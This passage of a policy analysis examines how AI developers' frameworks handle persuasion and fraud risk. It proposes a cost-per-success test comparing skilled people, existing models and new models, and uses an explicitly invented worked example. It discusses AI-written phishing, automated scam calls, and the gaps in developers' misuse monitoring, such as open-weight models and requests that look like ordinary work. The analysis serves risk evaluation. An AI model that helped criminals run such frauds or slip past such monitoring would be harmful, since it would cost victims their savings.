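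These results don't show that a model with a higher persuasion score would make a better scammer. A reason for some caution is that, in Google's own studies, the model changed people's opinions on public policy without getting them to give more money.

Researchers could check the link by giving the same models a persuasion test and a fraud test. Ten models would confirm a very close relationship (a correlation of about 0.8), but confirming a moderate one (0.5) would take about 30. Newer models would probably do better on both tests because they are better at most things. Even if that explained the link, the persuasion score would still be a useful warning, at least until a developer trained a model to be unusually persuasive or unusually restrained. For now, a high persuasion score is a good reason to run a fraud test, though the score is a poor substitute for that test.

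### Defenses outside the model

How much a model helps criminals steal also depends on the defenses they face. For example, the automated caller built by Figueiredo and colleagues did less than half as well against people given the strongest warning as against people given none. A bank that holds suspicious payments can reduce losses without making anyone harder to persuade. No fixed score on a persuasion test can therefore mark where a model becomes dangerous.

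Google's critical capability level (CCL) for manipulation depends on the harm a model would cause as well as on its ability, so it can account for defenses such as banks, mail filters and wary relatives. The published tests included none of these defenses.

A developer could deal with this by measuring uplift with normal defenses running. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends something similar for dangerous abilities in general. It proposes that evaluators specify an attacker and what that attacker already has, then measure which obstacles the model removes, which remain, and whether the same ability also helps defenders. Musheno discusses hacking, biology and nuclear weapons, but the approach also suits fraud well, because a criminal with a very persuasive chatbot still needs somewhere to send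 the money.

Testers would have to decide whose defenses count as normal. British banks must reimburse most people who are tricked into transferring money, while the largest American banks behind Zelle rarely did so in 2023. A company that releases a model worldwide can't assume British protections, so it should probably test against the weakest defenses that are common in a large market. It would also have to repeat the test, because scammers learn to get around filters and banks sometimes relax checks that annoy customers.

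### Models that criminals already have

Czybik and colleagues got clicks for about 30 cents each using small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. A criminal who can do that loses little if a developer restricts its best model.

Google accepts a version of this argument. When it decides whether to release a model that has reached one of its misuse thresholds, it can consider whether other public models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards. If so, its release adds little risk. This reasoning is sensible for one company, but if every developer follows it, each can justify a release by pointing to the others' models. Google also says that some safeguards will do society much less good unless the whole industry adopts them.

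The argument is stronger for phishing emails than for other frauds, but even phishing could get worse. At Braunschweig, the emails the researcher wrote by hand drew clicks at about 2.3 times the rate of the automated ones. A frontier model that wrote as well as the researcher, for a few cents an email, would be a real gain for criminals. It might even write better, since the researcher had only seven minutes for each person.

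Frauds that depend on long conversations or live calls may need stronger models. A small model that can write one good email may contradict itself after a week of chat, and the 2024 calling system paused too long and interrupted people. Restricting a frontier model could, for a while, keep criminals from automating these frauds well.

That delay would last only until open-weight models caught up, and it would help most if defenders used the time. They may be slow to do so. Some Australian banks still hadn't introduced checks on payees' names three years after the country's scam losses peaked.

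### Many small losses

Developers write safety frameworks mainly to prevent disasters, whereas most frauds cause losses for one person or company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which explains how the company complies with Californian and European rules, covers risks of severe harm, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The €95 million stolen from an Italian bank was less than an eighth of that $1 billion threshold.

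Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the successor to its 2025 framework, has four criteria for a catastrophic outcome. The outcome must be plausible, cause devastating harm on a large scale, be impossible today without general-purpose AI, and be either immediate or beyond repair. Meta leaves harms that develop gradually, or that people can partly undo, to its other safety work.

Fraud doesn't fit the last criterion well, because losses accumulate one victim at a time and banks sometimes recover the money. Meta still lists large-scale fraud as a catastrophic outcome. It may be thinking of victims who never recover their savings, but it doesn't explain how fraud meets each criterion.

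Small losses can still add up to severe harm. Americans reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, so a model that raised losses by 5% would cause more than $1 billion of harm in a year. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that minor harm to individuals could add up to large-scale harm to society.

Whether OpenAI's definition would cover such a rise depends on what counts as a single incident. If each victim is a separate incident, hardly any fraud will qualify. If a syndicate's whole campaign is one incident, it would need about 48,000 victims to qualify at the FBI's average loss of $20,700. A threshold based on total annual losses would suit fraud better than either interpretation.

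Crime figures couldn't reveal a 5% rise due to one model, so developers would need a test they could run before release.

### A test based on cost per success

A useful fraud test would compare at least three attackers: skilled people, the best model criminals can already get, and the new model. Each would pursue the same goal against similar targets. Their messages would go through ordinary mail filters and their calls over ordinary phone lines, with no allowlisting. The test would count credentials entered or money sent, not clicks or changes of opinion.

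Testers would then calculate:

cost per success = cost per person approached ÷ share of people approached who comply

The cost should include computing, web domains, phone charges and any human labor, including the labor spent on people who never comply.

The participants would have to consent beforehand, and the researchers would return any money. A test of the most harmful scams, such as a fake romance that lasts for months, would probably never get ethical approval. Developers would have to estimate the danger of those scams from shorter conversations.

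Google already uses a similar method to assess hacking risks. For its assessment of Gemini 3 Pro, it studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years and divided each into seven stages. One or two experts per attack estimated what each stage had cost, and Google estimated how much of the stage AI could foreseeably automate. It used these estimates to judge how much a model might reduce an attacker's costs. Its manipulation test instead measured changes in opinion and behavior.

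The same method could divide a fraud into finding targets, reaching them, winning their trust, getting the payment and laundering the money. Testing each stage separately would be much cheaper than testing complete frauds, but it could miss connections between stages. For example, a more convincing first message might attract people who later refuse to pay.

#### Which alternative to compare with

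The result can depend on the baseline. Google measures the extra harm from misuse against a world without generative AI. On that basis, the small models at Braunschweig already cut the cost of a click nearly fiftyfold, compared with a writer paid $30 an hour. A new model that drew 2.3 times as many clicks at the same price would cut it more than a hundredfold. Compared with the small models, the new model would cut the cost by little more than half.

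The comparison with existing models better reflects what one release adds. But if each new model halves the cost of fraud, five releases cut it to 1/32 of what it was, even though no single release stands out. A developer could guard against this by also comparing each model with the ones criminals had two years earlier.

#### An illustrative trigger

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a criminal chats with people for several days and then asks for a payment. After paying money launderers, he keeps an average of $300 from each victim. A test with ordinary filters and bank checks running gives these results:

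| | Skilled person | Best existing model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per person approached | $12 | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| Share who pay | 2% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Cost per success | $600 | $400 | $40 |

The developer has promised to add safeguards before releasing a model that meets two conditions:

- It makes a successful fraud at least five times cheaper than the cheapest alternative criminals already have.
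- It brings the cost per success below what the criminal keeps from each victim.

The new model meets both. Each success costs $40, compared with $400 for the best existing model, and a fraud that used to lose money now earns $260 per victim. The new model is only half as persuasive as the skilled person, so a threshold that required it to match human persuaders would have failed to identify the danger.

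Better defenses can change the result without any change in the model:

| Defenses | Skilled person | Best existing model | New model | Trigger met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | $600 | $400 | $40 | Yes |
| Banks also stop nine in ten of these payments | $6,000 | $4,000 | $400 | No |
| Chat services also block nine in ten automated scams, but no human ones | $600 | $4,000 | $400 | No |

In the second row, the best alternative still costs ten times as much as the new model, because the banks stop everyone's payments equally. But a success now costs more than the criminal keeps, which is why the trigger needs both conditions. In the third row, the skilled person becomes the cheapest alternative, costing only 1.5 times as much as the new model.

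These results would need regular checking. If computing costs halved while the banks kept their stricter controls, each success with the new model would cost the attacker $200, and the fraud would be profitable again.

The test would also have to be large. If each model approached 10,000 people, the new one would get about 100 payments and the existing one about 10. The 95% confidence interval for the cost ratio would be about 5 to 19, which barely meets the first condition. The test would need fewer participants if it counted an earlier step that more people take, such as entering bank details.

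The developer would also have to estimate the fraud's scale, because a profitable fraud isn't necessarily a severe one. If each victim lost $500, losses would reach $1 billion after two million victims. At a 1% success rate, criminals would have to approach 200 million people, at a cost of $80 million. The computing would be affordable given the $600 million they would keep, but they might run out of mule accounts long before losses reached $1 billion.

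### Keep, drop or redefine

Developers have taken three approaches to persuasion thresholds, and a company can use more than one. For example, it can monitor for misuse and also test its models before release.

#### Keeping the threshold

Google has kept its threshold for manipulation. One advantage is that the company decides what to do before it has a finished model it wants to sell. A threshold can also cover harms other than fraud, such as voter manipulation, for which belief change is a more natural measure.

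In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz criticizes OpenAI for removing persuasion from its framework. He argues that the company treats the danger as "mundane and reversible" and doubts it will stay that way. If he is right, a developer that waits for evidence of harm may act too late. This worry is more serious for open-weight models, which a developer can't take back after release.

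Google DeepMind (2026) describes the manipulation threshold as covering direct interactions with AI, so the main gap for fraud is AI-written phishing emails that a criminal sends himself. Google says it may extend its lower tier, which covers significant harm, to more risks. Adding manipulation to that tier would help with frauds that cause less than severe harm.

#### Relying on monitoring

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation as a risk but sets no levels for it, although it sets three each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The company says it is at an early stage of working out how to assess manipulation. It argues that monitoring for misuse after release, and similar measures, may address many of the risks better than testing before release. The framework's description of the risk covers influence operations, election interference and other campaigns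 to sway public opinion, but doesn't mention fraud.

Shyam Krishna, who researches AI policy at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own rules on how people use its models. That is a reasonable way to handle some frauds, because real misuse shows which scams criminals find worth running, something researchers in a laboratory have to guess. Monitoring misuse also doesn't require agreement on a threshold for when a model is too persuasive.

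But a developer's monitoring misses criminals who run open-weight models themselves or whose requests look like ordinary work. The developer also rarely learns whether a victim paid.

Companies that run social networks can see more. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* describes action against a network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that used AI-generated posts to find targets for gift-card fraud. A platform can remove such accounts whichever model wrote the posts. Meta also reports that attempts to misuse its AI for cyberattacks are heavily concentrated in the early stages of an attack. If the same is true of fraud, a developer's monitoring will mostly catch people while they are preparing scams. That is a good time to stop them, but it provides little evidence of how much they would have stolen.

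#### Redefining the threshold around fraud

Meta has gone furthest in this direction. Its first framework (Meta, 2025) described a model that could automate a whole scam for "significantly less than the cost of services on the black market". The newer version no longer requires full automation. It covers fraud that becomes much larger because AI automates any of several tasks, such as choosing victims, building trust or moving money, much more cheaply or quickly than is possible without frontier AI.

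The change broadens the threshold, which is sensible because a model can help criminals a great deal even if people still do some of the work. But the old baseline was easier to measure, because investigators can find out what criminals charge for a scam service, but nobody can observe what fraud would cost in a world without frontier AI. Black-market prices also include the benefit of models that criminals already use, so they are closer to the best available alternative.

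Meta has also relaxed its 2025 commitment not to release a model that comes close to the threshold. It can now release such a model if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

Meta's examples of dangerous abilities for its fraud threshold go well beyond persuasion, and include moving money through long chains of accounts while avoiding money-laundering checks, and running tens of thousands of realistic accounts across different platforms. A model could reach the threshold through these abilities even if it was no more persuasive than its predecessors. This is the main advantage of a fraud threshold over a persuasion threshold, since laundering and access to accounts may limit criminals more than the quality of their messages.

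Meta gives no numerical threshold for fraud, which is the weakness of its approach. For hacking, it treats a model as high risk, pending harder tests, if the model solves at least 75% of the simple challenges in any category, with ten attempts at each. For fraud, Meta says only that it will identify the largest obstacles criminals face, test whether a model removes them, and set thresholds for each. A published limit on cost per success would let outsiders judge whether the company had kept its promise.

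A persuasion score could then serve as a quick first check. A developer would run the full fraud test only on models that scored much higher than their predecessors or gained other abilities useful for fraud, such as holding live phone conversations. After release, the developer could check the test results against evidence from monitoring. If investigators found a gang profiting from a scam rated unprofitable in the test, the developer would know to correct its cost estimates before assessing the next model.
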